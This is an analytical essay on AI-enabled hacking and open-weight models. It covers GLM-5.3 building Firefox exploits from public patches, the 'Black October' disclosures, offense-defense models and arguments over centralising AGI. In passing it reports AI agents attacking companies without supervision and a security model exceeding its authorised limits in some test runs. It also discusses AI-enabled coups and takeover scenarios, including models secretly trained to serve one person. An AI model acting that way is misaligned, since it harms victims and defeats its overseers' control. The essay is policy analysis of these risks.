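Benchmarks cannot show whether a model threatens software that people use. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a trial by Epoch AI on Mozilla's Firefox browser, which has about 200 million users.

The trial concerned the patch gap, the time between when a fix is published and when it reaches users' computers. Firefox is open-source, so once Mozilla publishes a fix, anyone can read it, and a skilled person can work out what flaw it repairs. Users' browsers still have that flaw until they receive the update. Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to build a web page that could steal a file from a visitor's computer, using only information that was public when each Firefox version came out.

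It succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October, and a visitor only had to load the page for the attack to work. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

The full cost was much higher. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including early experiments and a realistic offline copy of the browser's environment. It designed the set-up to simulate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a hacker might not have been able to build it. An attacker would need to build it only once, though, and could then share it.

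Against the most recent versions of Firefox, GLM-5.3 needed both the patch gap and a separate, unpublished flaw to get past the browser's other protections. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October, and Ament and colleagues expect the fix to make similar attacks harder. The attacks on Chrome all failed, even though Epoch AI spent about as much on them. GLM-5.3 had produced 50 exploits for V8, but V8 is only one component of Chrome, and the browser has further defences around it. Ament and colleagues warn that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might still succeed.

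Attackers could already exploit the patch gap before GLM-5.3. In May, The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* described how the security researcher Himanshu Anand had used a language model to build an exploit from patches to React, a popular tool for making websites. He did in half an hour what used to take experts days. In 2017, organisations had 59 days to install Microsoft's patch before the WannaCry attack. GLM-5.3 now lets attackers do this work without depending on a company that might notice and close their account.

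### Black October

Seven weeks after the weights came out, so many serious security problems became public within a few days that specialists called the month "Black October". Most were flaws that somebody had found and reported. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* points out that a newly disclosed flaw does not necessarily mean an attack has happened.

The most alarming flaws, a pair known as PHP2Shell, were in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites whose server language is known. They could let a stranger take control of a machine running PHP. Sundararajan writes in *Black October* that people had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. Two groups of defenders now did so with AI, and neither needed an open-weight model. Calif used OpenAI's closed models, and Wiz, which belongs to Google, used its own models.

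A mistake spoiled the attempt to repair PHP quietly. The maintainers announced the problem about 18 hours before the patch was due so that website owners could prepare. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* recounts that a video demonstrating the flaw then came out by accident, more than 12 hours before the patch, and that others used AI to work out the details from it. A security company also published its version of the repair six hours early. In both cases, a single slip undid the caution of everyone else who knew, and it didn't require bad intentions.

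Governments advised organisations to take vulnerable systems offline, and several European government websites became unavailable. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, reported that attempts to exploit PHP rose from thousands before the leak to millions. Most of those attempts may have failed. The Straits Times' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, a Reuters report from 23 October, found tentative evidence in the PHP case that more disclosed flaws do not necessarily lead to more successful attacks.

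Other discoveries followed within days. GitLab, a tool for software developers, fixed a flaw that had been in its releases for 12 years and rated it ten out of ten for severity. Oracle fixed one in the programming language Java that it rated 9.1. An Indian company turned out to have issued security keys of three digits or fewer when they should have had 116, and one was the number 4. According to Hindustan Times, AI was probably involved in finding the GitLab and Java flaws. The Indian company said AI might also have been involved in finding the weak keys.

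VulnCheck, a security company, found that the number of newly discovered flaws had doubled within a year, partly because of AI. This could be good news, since many of the flaws were old and attackers might otherwise have found them first. Project Glasswing alone had identified more than 10,000 in critical software. Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used program curl, says that the flaws AI finds tend to be exotic and hard for criminals to use. PHP2Shell was an exception, because at least one published demonstration made it simple to exploit.

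### Who attacked, and with which models?

Real attacks happened in the same weeks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* cites a Reuters report of 19 October that a criminal had sent AI agents to break into more than 100 companies without supervision. Two days later, Microsoft announced that a hacker was using an AI tool called ARTEX to automate attacks on hundreds of organisations. Japanese and South Korean companies suffered a wave of attacks, which one Japanese security executive compared to carpet bombing.

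None of this shows what GLM-5.3 contributed. The Center for AI Safety does not name the models behind these attacks, and in some cases even the involvement of AI is a guess. Many people suspected that AI was used in an attack on refrigerators in French supermarkets, but nobody had publicly confirmed it. Researchers at the security company Claroty showed that this was plausible by using AI to produce exploits for the same refrigerators in 28 minutes for about $6. The compromise of the software company AOMEI, which people discussed as part of Black October, took place between April and July, before the weights of GLM-5.3 were public.

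| Event | Flaw or attack? | Known or suspected use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| PHP2Shell | Flaws found by defenders, then millions of attempted attacks | OpenAI's closed models and Wiz's own models found the flaws |
| Microsoft's record update, with over 1,400 repairs | Flaws | Claude, a closed model, apparently helped to find many |
| Flaws in GitLab and Java | Flaws | Probably AI, model unknown |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies | Attacks | AI agents, model not named |
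| ARTEX campaign | Attacks | AI tool, model not named |
| French supermarket refrigerators | Attack | Suspected only |
| Six versions of Firefox | Trial by researchers | GLM-5.3 |

The clearest evidence about attackers using open-weight models concerns weaker models. *China’s hackers use DeepSeek for attacks, researchers say*, published by The Straits Times in August, reports the Taiwanese security company TeamT5's finding that groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine work and to write malicious software. Researchers could not always identify the model, but scripts and logs showed that DeepSeek was used at several stages of an attack. Some groups also used ChatGPT and Claude Code, so keeping a model closed does not completely prevent attackers from using it.

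These hackers considered more than capability when choosing a model. They liked DeepSeek because it was cheap, adaptable and had weak safeguards, and the researchers thought Kimi K3 was too expensive for them to run. Cost is less likely to deter them from using GLM-5.3, which has 320 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Moonshot's largest models. Epoch AI's $1,000 attacks also suggest that an organised group could afford to use it.

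Attackers were making progress before any of these models came out. IT Brew's *What you need to know about Google’s AI exploit discovery* reported in May that Google had identified the first criminals known to have used AI to help develop an exploit for a flaw that defenders didn't know about. They had planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it first. An increase in AI-assisted attacks after August could therefore be partly due to an earlier trend.

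Defenders used the open models too. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that Z.ai's models helped the security company Tenzai win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines, government agencies and other organisations. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in July to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents. An organisation under attack can run such a model on its own computers immediately, without applying for access.

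### Would an open Mythos have been "fine"?

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, saw little evidence in early October that much had changed, even though GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous and its weights had been public for over a month. He suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April. He expected that there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trouble and not a sudden jump in risk. He thought people who warned about open weights had made a testable prediction that was about to be proved wrong.

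Black October followed, and on 30 October Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, quoting some of the earlier warnings. The podcast host Rob Wiblin had said that if Mythos fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states, "it would be an actual disaster". Anthropic had written that the consequences of such capabilities spreading "could be severe" for economies, public safety and national security. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz had predicted "chaos". Lambert considers this closer to the truth, but notes that the chaos has so far mostly affected people who run large digital services.

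Lambert largely stands by his claim but is nervous about it, and he says he is not a security expert. He concedes that he should have defined "fine". He had in mind an expensive and difficult change in how the industry writes and repairs software, and he accepts that the word understates this to anyone who was not expecting a turbulent period. He still distinguishes between technology companies having to work much harder and public infrastructure failing.

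On that definition, the evidence up to the end of October mostly supports him about GLM-5.3. The European government sites went offline as a precaution, and the flaws behind the outage were found through closed models. Lambert also mentions a security incident at Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange from which hackers may have stolen billions. But he regards cryptocurrency as a poor guide because thieves were robbing such companies long before AI could help them.

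His claim about April is much harder to support with what happened after August. By the time GLM-5.3 was public, defenders had been using Mythos Preview for more than four months. If Mythos Preview's weights had leaked in April, attackers would have had the same ability before defenders had repaired any of the flaws found through Glasswing. How much the head start mattered depends on how many of those flaws defenders had repaired by the end of August, which we can't tell from the number found. A calm September could mean that the danger was exaggerated or that the head start worked.

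Two months is also a short period to judge from. NotPetya came 74 days after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, and Lambert wrote roughly 63 days after the release of GLM-5.3. A skilled intruder may go unnoticed for months. Lambert's reassurance is reasonable for the first weeks, when many people could have used the model to cause widespread destruction and apparently did not.

### Moonshot removes hacking data from its model

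Another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, responded to these fears by limiting its new model's hacking ability. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, it said it had removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and practice exercises but kept general programming. According to The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It planned to publish K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November.

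On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, while a similar unrestricted version scored 90.5%. K3.1 Pro failed twice as often but kept about nine-tenths of the unrestricted version's score. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures. If they are right, they suggest that a developer can reduce a model's hacking ability somewhat while keeping it useful for programming, but that the two skills overlap too much for this method to remove most of the danger.

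Moonshot's promise refers to the absolute frontier, which includes the best closed models, so the company could keep its word and still publish the most dangerous open-weight model. K3.1 Pro did better than its predecessor despite the restrictions, and Ament and colleagues note that early benchmark results suggest it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at the kind of work in the Firefox trial. Others could also train the missing skills back in. GLM-5.3 shows how much later training can add to an existing base model, though Z.ai has far more expertise and computing power than most people who download weights.

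Moonshot still showed restraint, because it chose to publish a model that scores worse than it could have. A week earlier, China had proposed export controls that would cover some AI hacking tools, so the company may have been acting on expected regulation as well as conscience.

### Which premises the episode tests

The episode strongly supports the premise that dangerous capabilities spread. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public, but a comparable ability to write exploits became available to everyone about 20 weeks after the model was announced. Z.ai did not steal Mythos Preview or need Anthropic's agreement. Moonshot's later restraint could not undo the release of GLM-5.3, because copies were already circulating.

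These events also bear on whether one actor is enough to cause a catastrophe. The criminal with AI agents reached more than 100 companies, which would once have required a large gang or a lot of time. But each break-in harmed one company, and even a few hundred of them are far from a catastrophe. PHP2Shell could have caused harm on a larger scale because so many websites shared the same flaw. The patch arrived within about a day, although at first it did not cover older versions that many sites still used.

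The tests of GLM-5.3 provide much less evidence about whether reckless people can use it. Experts ran all of them, and none compared beginners with and without the model, the comparison Hong and colleagues made in biology. The attackers researchers have been able to describe are mostly state-linked groups or thieves. They want secrets or money, so they have reasons to keep their targets' computers working. Someone who wanted to shut down as many hospitals as possible would use the same capability very differently, and no such person has yet appeared among the publicly known users of GLM-5.3.

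## Can defenders with better AI contain the few who are reckless?

If most holders of AGI are careful, and they also have the best models and most of the chips, they could keep the reckless few from deciding the outcome by looking for weaknesses, watching for attacks and repairing the damage. Similarly, every large city has people who would set fire to buildings, but the people who want to protect the buildings are far more numerous and have more money, and nearly all the buildings are still standing.

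How well defenders with better AI can contain reckless actors depends on what those actors want. A reckless actor would have to defeat all the careful ones together to rule the world, but would only have to get past them once to kill a million people.

### Would somebody strike first?

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Herd expects a disaster even if researchers learn to make AI do what its makers intend.

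He expects the first AGIs to obey whoever owns them. The people in charge of AGI projects tend to like power and to prefer their own values to those of humanity as a whole, and an AI that follows instructions is probably easier to build and correct than one that works for everyone's good.

He then argues that the first owners of AGI will probably not stop others from building it. Stopping them would require what AI researchers call a pivotal act. If AI improves fairly slowly, an early AGI could not melt every rival's chips, so it would have to sabotage rival projects by hacking and then monitor the world for new ones. This could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try.

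AGI therefore spreads, and soon each system can improve itself. Herd compares the owners to players in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. In a repeated game, an attacker has to fear punishment in the next round, but if the first attack wins, there is no next round. Herd thinks the first attack probably would win, even against excellent computer security, because the attacker could bypass that security. An AGI could hide, build factories that copy themselves, underground or far from Earth if necessary, and keep improving until it had a weapon nobody could stop.

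Finally, one of the growing number of owners orders an attack. If the most vicious owners attack while better people hope for peace, Herd thinks the result could be extinction or a permanent dystopia.

Commenters on the essay mostly disputed the claim that striking first gives a large advantage. One thought biotechnology came closest to favouring attackers that much, but doubted that every other field did. Another argued that if a first strike can defeat everybody, the first owner of AGI can use one to stop the rest, and if it can't, later attackers will fail too. Herd answered that a first strike can succeed and still be bloody, so careful owners may wait until somebody worse strikes.

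The claim also depends on how fast the hidden AGI improves. Suppose it starts with 1% of the defenders' capability, and the defenders' capability doubles every six months. The hidden AGI never catches up if it improves at the same rate, but if its capability doubles every two months, it catches up in about 20 months. An attacker might improve faster by taking risks that others refuse, but rapid progress would probably need a large number of chips, which are hard to hide.

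After the discussion, Herd still thought none of the suggested solutions would work, but he now expected the first owners to see the danger and attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one. He thought a handful of AGIs under a few governments might coexist for a time, though not indefinitely without some new way to cooperate. He hoped the first owners would soon end decentralised development with a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AGI, and enforce the ban with as little force as possible.

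### Limits that only defenders respect

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety writer, reached much the same view in his 2022 essay *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* According to a footnote in Herd's essay, Byrnes focuses on a misaligned AGI that attacks soon, before society has strengthened its defences, mainly by triggering a full nuclear exchange. Herd thinks this is less likely because he expects AGI to follow instructions and its first owners to avoid apocalyptic attacks.

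*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that good AI may also fail to stop bad AI because it has to obey the law. An attacker's AI can copy itself onto hacked servers, take money from hacked accounts and use it to hire people. A defender's AI has an owner whom a court can hold responsible. A private security company may protect its client's computers but can do little outside them. The police have to wait until someone breaks the law, and they have no authority abroad. An army or secret service can act in other countries, but the target may treat this as an act of war.

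Defenders also have moral limits that reckless attackers lack. Suppose an attacker is using a hospital's computers to spread malicious software. Switching the computers off might stop the attack, but a careful defender would hesitate to do it while patients depended on them.

In return, the law gives defenders advantages that attackers lack, such as steady funding, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities. Against ordinary crime, these are usually enough to keep order, though not to prevent every murder. The post warns that an attacker can defeat the whole defence by winning in just one field, if that field is enough for a takeover. It calls this a theorem, but it is closer to a definition, and whether any such field exists is an open question. The post rates biology as strongly favouring attackers at present, but describes its ratings as speculative.

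### What happens when both sides get stronger

People often describe the offence-defence balance as a fixed ratio, such as three to one if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half of a country's border gives almost no protection, because the enemy can walk round it, so doubling its length much more than doubles the protection.

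Their software example concerns zero-days, flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders do not. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. Attackers find *A* of them and defenders find *D*, each at random and independently of the other side. Defenders miss a fraction (*N* − *D*)/*N* of all the flaws, so the expected number of zero-days is

*A* × (*N* − *D*) / *N*

The formula holds until one side has found everything. With 100 flaws, it gives these results:

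| Flaws attackers find | Zero-days if defenders find as many | Zero-days if defenders find twice as many, up to all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 25 | 18.8 | 12.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 0 |
| 90 | 9 | 0 |

Better tools for finding flaws help attackers at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws. Later the tools help defenders, who eventually find nearly all the flaws. If defenders find twice as many flaws as attackers, the danger at its peak is half as great and the peak comes sooner. This supports the hope that defenders can contain the reckless few, since careful actors with more money and better AI can get through the dangerous period faster.

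Garfinkel and Dafoe find that this pattern occurs when four conditions hold: any fully protected point is safe, defenders can protect every point with enough effort, defenders who make less effort leave gaps that attackers can exploit, and an attack succeeds only if it gets through at one or more points.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, 4% of the missiles get through. On average, fewer than one missile gets through in an attack of 10, and 40 get through in an attack of 1,000. If both sides multiply their arsenals by 100, the attacker gains, because the defenders still can't fill the sky with interceptors.

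In the software model, programmers add no new flaws during the contest. In reality they add them constantly, so defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The model also treats the two sides' discoveries as unrelated. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which favours defenders. This may have happened at the Pwn2Own hacking competition in Berlin. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed a Firefox flaw found with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two days before the competition, and that five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. If they withdrew because of the fix, several teams had been relying on a flaw that an AI had also found.

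Even a few zero-days can be too many. Suppose defenders have fixed 97 of the 100 flaws and an attacker finds 50 of the 100 at random. On average the attacker has only 1.5 zero-days, but the chance of having at least one is 88%. The defence has almost succeeded against a thief who needs a steady supply, but it has mostly failed against someone who needs a single way into one important system.

### How much protection does a lead buy?

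Defenders need time to install a repair after they find a flaw, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. WannaCry spread through a flaw that Microsoft had already repaired, and GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox partly by analysing published fixes. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out this delay, because it treats a flaw as useless to attackers as soon as defenders find it.

Suppose that careful actors get a powerful model some months before attackers do, and that they use it to repair vulnerable systems. Half of the systems that are still vulnerable get the repair every two months. After two months 50% remain exposed, and after four months 25%. With a lead of five months, the share still exposed when attackers catch up is

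0.5^(5/2) = 18%

The result is very sensitive to both the lead and the speed of patching:

| Time to patch half the remaining systems | 3-month lead | 5-month lead | 7-month lead | 10-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 3% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 2 months | 35% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
| 4 months | 59% | 42% | 30% | 18% |

Patching twice as fast reduces exposure exactly as much as doubling the lead. A developer can hold back its own model but has little control over when a rival publishes a similar one, while defenders have more influence over how quickly they install updates.

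These figures are illustrative, and real patching is slower and less complete. Someone first has to find the flaws and write the repairs. If that takes two months of a five-month lead, only three months remain to install them, which leaves 35% of systems exposed. Some machines may never be repaired, because their maker has gone out of business or nobody remembers that they exist. If these make up 10% of the total, even five full months of installing repairs leaves 26% exposed, and no lead can bring the figure below 10%.

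Whether 18% is tolerable depends on what the exposed systems do. Criminals may steal a lot of money if the systems are home computers, but if they include the controls of a few large power stations, the average hardly matters because attacks on those stations could cause widespread blackouts.

### Why germs are harder than software

A programmer can write a patch and send it to millions of computers within hours, but a vaccine has to go through trials and factories, and then health workers have to give it to billions of people, some of whom will refuse. Garfinkel and Dafoe leave pathogens to future work, but the condition that defenders can protect every point looks much harder to meet when the points are people.

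Defenders of software can also search the same code as the attackers before any attack begins, but most vaccines can't be designed until the germ appears. The exception is a vaccine that works against a whole family of germs. If cases double every week, one case becomes about a million in 20 weeks. A five-month lead in AI doesn't give anyone immunity, though it might help scientists prepare to design a vaccine faster.

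Defenders have one advantage in biology, because they don't have to protect everybody to stop an outbreak. If each infected person would otherwise infect five others, an outbreak shrinks once more than 80% of people are immune. Defenders can also combine cheaper measures. If each case would otherwise infect four others, air filters that prevent half of these infections reduce the number to two, and precautions that prevent 60% of the remainder reduce it to 0.8. The outbreak then dies out, even though neither measure would stop it alone. Filters also work against airborne germs that nobody has identified, so people can install them in advance.

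Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier, as long as these don't give more power to a central authority. He calls this "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", and restates the proposal in *d/acc* (2025).

For example, he imagines a new pandemic in 2042. Pocket devices can detect the virus in the air a day after scientists sequence it, and hospitals anywhere can soon make a vaccine from public instructions. Most people rely on filtered air. About 60% also put on a mask when their device detects the virus and stay home if they test positive. The outbreak ends within two months, without coercion.

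Buterin thinks each part of the proposal needs the others. If technology spreads without better defences, people face either constant danger or a protector who takes permanent control. If a central authority provides the defence, it may cause the catastrophe itself. If careful people simply slow down, whoever cheats gets ahead.

The criticism Buterin found most convincing came from people who expect AGI within about three years and superintelligence three years later. If they are right, there is no time to build these defences, and someone also has to slow down the dangerous technology. His first answer is legal liability. This would extend to the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe, giving them a reason to secure it. If liability were not enough, he would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

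His approach suits air filters, which are useful only for defence. It is harder to apply to AI that finds software flaws, because the same discovery can be used to fix the software or to break into it. The outcome depends on who gets the model first and how quickly they act.

### OpenAI's Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI's Daybreak programme, like Anthropic's Project Glasswing, gives approved defenders access to hacking abilities that the company withholds from the public. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers. Daybreak Blue offers general models with fewer filters on security work. Daybreak Red offers models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking, and customers may use them only for authorised work.

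Without such access, safeguards meant to stop attackers can also block defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (August 2026) reported that many defenders were getting frequent refusals from leading models. In OpenAI's own test of advanced requests, such as how to bypass a login, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, and Daybreak Blue access raised this only to 2.0%. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Daybreak Red, completed 95%.

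On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released its successor, GPT-6 Cyber, to selected Daybreak Red customers. OpenAI rates its hacking ability as "Critical", the same level as GPT-6 Astra. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that, given suitable tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person directing each step.

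Most of the evidence about GPT-6 Cyber comes from OpenAI. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* notes that independent verification was limited when the model came out.

| Result | Who reported it | Support from outside OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 81 previously unknown, serious flaws in Firefox | OpenAI | Mozilla rated them high severity, and a Firefox engineer confirmed that the model found serious flaws and helped with fixes |
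| Working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, 588 of them previously unknown | OpenAI | None reported at release |
| 48.5% on ExploitGym, a test of exploiting known flaws, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | None reported at release |
| Went outside its authorised limits in 0.07% of test runs, against 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI | None reported at release |
| Two unknown flaws in software used with power-grid equipment | OpenAI and Dragos | Dragos, an industrial security company, ran the test, but it is OpenAI's partner |

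The Firefox result is the best supported. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), Mozilla had already strengthened the browser with several generations of leading models. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, defenders had not come close to finding every flaw, even in one of the world's most carefully examined programs. Each stronger model seems to make it possible to find more flaws. This favours defenders as long as they get the stronger model first, but they may have to repeat the work with every generation.

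The Linux result gives an idea of the pace, since GPT-5.6 Sol had produced exploits for only 166 flaws with the same testing system, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026). The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit, according to a TechCrunch report cited in The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*. Careful companies can easily afford that, but so could many criminals if they had a comparable model.

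Repairs are slower than discoveries. ETV Bharat reports that OpenAI had sent 304 critical findings to the software's maintainers with proposed patches, and that work on other fixes was continuing. The Vanguard USA also cites a CyberScoop report that developers had patched all the flaws, but ETV Bharat's account is more specific and fits OpenAI's figures for its wider open-source work. Across 41 projects, OpenAI counts 858 findings, 263 patches and 143 patches that maintainers have accepted. Some findings may be false alarms, so these numbers don't give a true repair rate. Users still have to install the accepted patches. OpenAI recognised the problem in June, when its *Daybreak* (2026) announced a shift from finding flaws towards automating repairs.

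The low rate of out-of-bounds behaviour matters too, because a defender's own AI can cause damage, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. But while OpenAI trains its model to stay within the limits a customer sets, an attacker can download an open-weight model and remove any limits it has.

Some security researchers told TechCrunch that the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against such attackers. Looser restrictions would help them, but would also make a stolen or dishonestly obtained account more dangerous. OpenAI has announced a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for government agencies and essential services with limited resources. These organisations are probably among the most likely to have unpatched systems when attackers catch up. Many will need staff to install the repairs as well as a model to find the flaws.

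## Would it be safer to keep advanced AI in fewer hands?

OpenAI and Anthropic both try to give careful people access to their strongest hacking models first. If that is wise for hacking tools, it might also be wise for AGI, and it might be safest for AGI to have only one holder.

Hardly anyone openly defends keeping advanced AI in fewer hands. In 2026 Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies backed open-weight models in an open letter. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* found nobody who admitted to leading the opposition. Anthropic did not sign, and said only that it supported open-weight models that lack dangerous capabilities. Yet Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, complains that people have largely failed to examine the instinct to centralise, and that a handful of companies are coming to decide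 who can work at the frontier. Both can be true, because a company can sign a letter in favour of open weights and still keep its best model for approved customers.

### The case for fewer hands

Every additional holder of AGI adds another chance of a reckless decision, and a single holder has no domestic rival to race against. Even *ai centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided essay about the dangers of a single project, grants that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards.

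Fewer holders also means fewer targets for thieves. If each of five projects has a 5% chance of having its model weights stolen, the chance of at least one theft is 23%, and one theft is enough to put a model in someone else's hands.

"Fewer hands" can mean going from millions of people with a downloaded model to five companies, or from five companies to one. The argument about reckless actors mostly concerns the first change, but the most detailed analysis covers the second.

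### One western project or several?

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which the research organisation calls a rough note, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would happen if the United States merged its AGI projects or closed all but the leading one. They use "western" to mean American because they expect no plausible AGI developers outside the United States and China.

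A single project would reduce racing between western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could restrain racing between separate projects. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine their rivals' systems, publish safety research and sell products that customers trust.

Centralising American AI development could either reduce or intensify racing with China. A country with a long lead has room to slow down at the most dangerous stage, so pooling American chips might reduce racing by speeding America up. Suppose the United States leads by six months, and centralising saves it four months of work but adds one month of bureaucracy. Its lead grows to nine months. If China centralises in response and saves five months, the American lead falls to four months, less than the original six. Pausing a project founded to beat China might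 also be politically difficult.

Forethought thinks a single project would be harder to steal from because it would have more money and the government's best protection. But it would attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. The government might also be able to secure several projects. Better security would keep out most thieves, but China is among the most capable, and centralising would give it a stronger motive to steal. A single project is therefore more likely to keep its model weights from criminals than from China. It also would not stop foreign developers from publishing their own weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3.

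It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have more resources than any of the projects it replaced, and fewer outside experts could expose its misconduct. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the government, since there is only one president to deal with. The government could require the project to let many companies adapt and sell its models, and could limit how it spends its money. Forethought considers such rules less reliable than competition, because a project that no longer needs customers can abandon the rules more easily.

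Davidson and Hadshar conclude that nobody should be confident that centralising would be good. Their own best guess, which they call very uncertain, is that it would do more harm than good because of the concentration of power. They list several ways they could be wrong:

- The government may be unable to secure several projects, or to stop them racing.
- China may not speed up in response.
- Somebody may design robust checks on a single project.
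- Centralisation may be inevitable, which would make the question moot.

They also have not modelled how the dangers compare. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%. A reader who thinks the risk is much higher might prefer a single project, if centralising reduces that risk at all. They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

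### Bad apples and good apples

The note leaves out an argument that a reader raised in the comments. Bostrom compares inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys its inventors. The commenter treats each new AGI as another draw, so more projects mean more draws. A safe AGI that arrives three months before a dangerous one may not help much.

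Davidson answers that a single responsible laboratory may be enough to make the others safe. It could find and share a way to make AGI safe, or show experimentally that ordinary training produces AI that seeks power. The commenter doubts that companies would give such valuable methods to competitors.

Suppose five projects each have some independent chance of making their AGI safe. The disagreement is over how many need to succeed. All five must if one bad project ruins everything, but one is enough if a good project can protect everyone.

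| Chance that each project succeeds | One project | Five, if all must succeed | Five, if one success is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 1% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | more than 99.9% |

In Hirshleifer's terms, the commenter sees a weakest-link problem, while Davidson sees a best-shot problem. Davidson thinks his view fits current AI and the next few years, but that the opposite could easily be true once AI can design weapons that end the world. On his view, the best number of projects may therefore fall as AI improves.

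### How a few people could seize power

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar argue that AI could remove an old protection against dictators. Someone seizing a country needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to run the government, and these people can refuse. If AI can do their jobs, their refusal can no longer stop the takeover.

They describe several ways this could happen. A head of state might insist on military AI that obeys him personally. The head of an AI company might secretly train its models to serve him, and those models might pass on the loyalty when they help build their successors. A small group might keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

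Having several developers reduces some of these risks more than others. Rivals can look for secret loyalties in each other's systems, and a small group gains less from its own systems if others have similar ones. But a president who wants personally obedient machines could order them from five suppliers as easily as from one. Nobody has yet carried out such a coup, so the argument rests on how people seized power in the past and on what AI might be able to replace.

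A dominant project might not need a coup to take power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, if AI improved itself fast enough, the first project to build AGI would become the world's government in practice. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) considers a project run jointly by several governments, which could give more countries a say but would still need checks on its own power.

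### Howard's argument against restricting models

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argues that restrictions meant to prevent misuse would create a more dangerous elite. Jeremy Howard, who teaches machine learning, wrote it in response to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most capable models.

He begins by comparing a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that any of these will never cause harm. To prevent all misuse, a regulator would have to keep people away from the model itself and offer only a limited service. Those with the full model could then do far more than everyone else. If AI turned out to be only moderately powerful, this gap would matter little, but the restrictions would also be unnecessary. If it became the most powerful technology in history, everyone who wanted power would try to get a full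 model. They could train one (which he thought cost about $100 million in 2023), steal one, or rise to the top of an organisation that had one.

Howard would instead regulate dangerous uses of AI, make people disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure, and secure things like DNA printers. He would let everyone have the models, because he expects most people to use them to create and protect.

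Howard's best point is that the people in charge can change. A company may be careful when a government gives it a privileged position, but that position will attract people who want power. However, if one attacker can do irreversible damage, it doesn't help much that most people are decent. He also thought limits on computing power would be impossible to enforce, because gamers could pool their graphics chips. Three years later, training runs over the internet were still far smaller than those of the leading developers.

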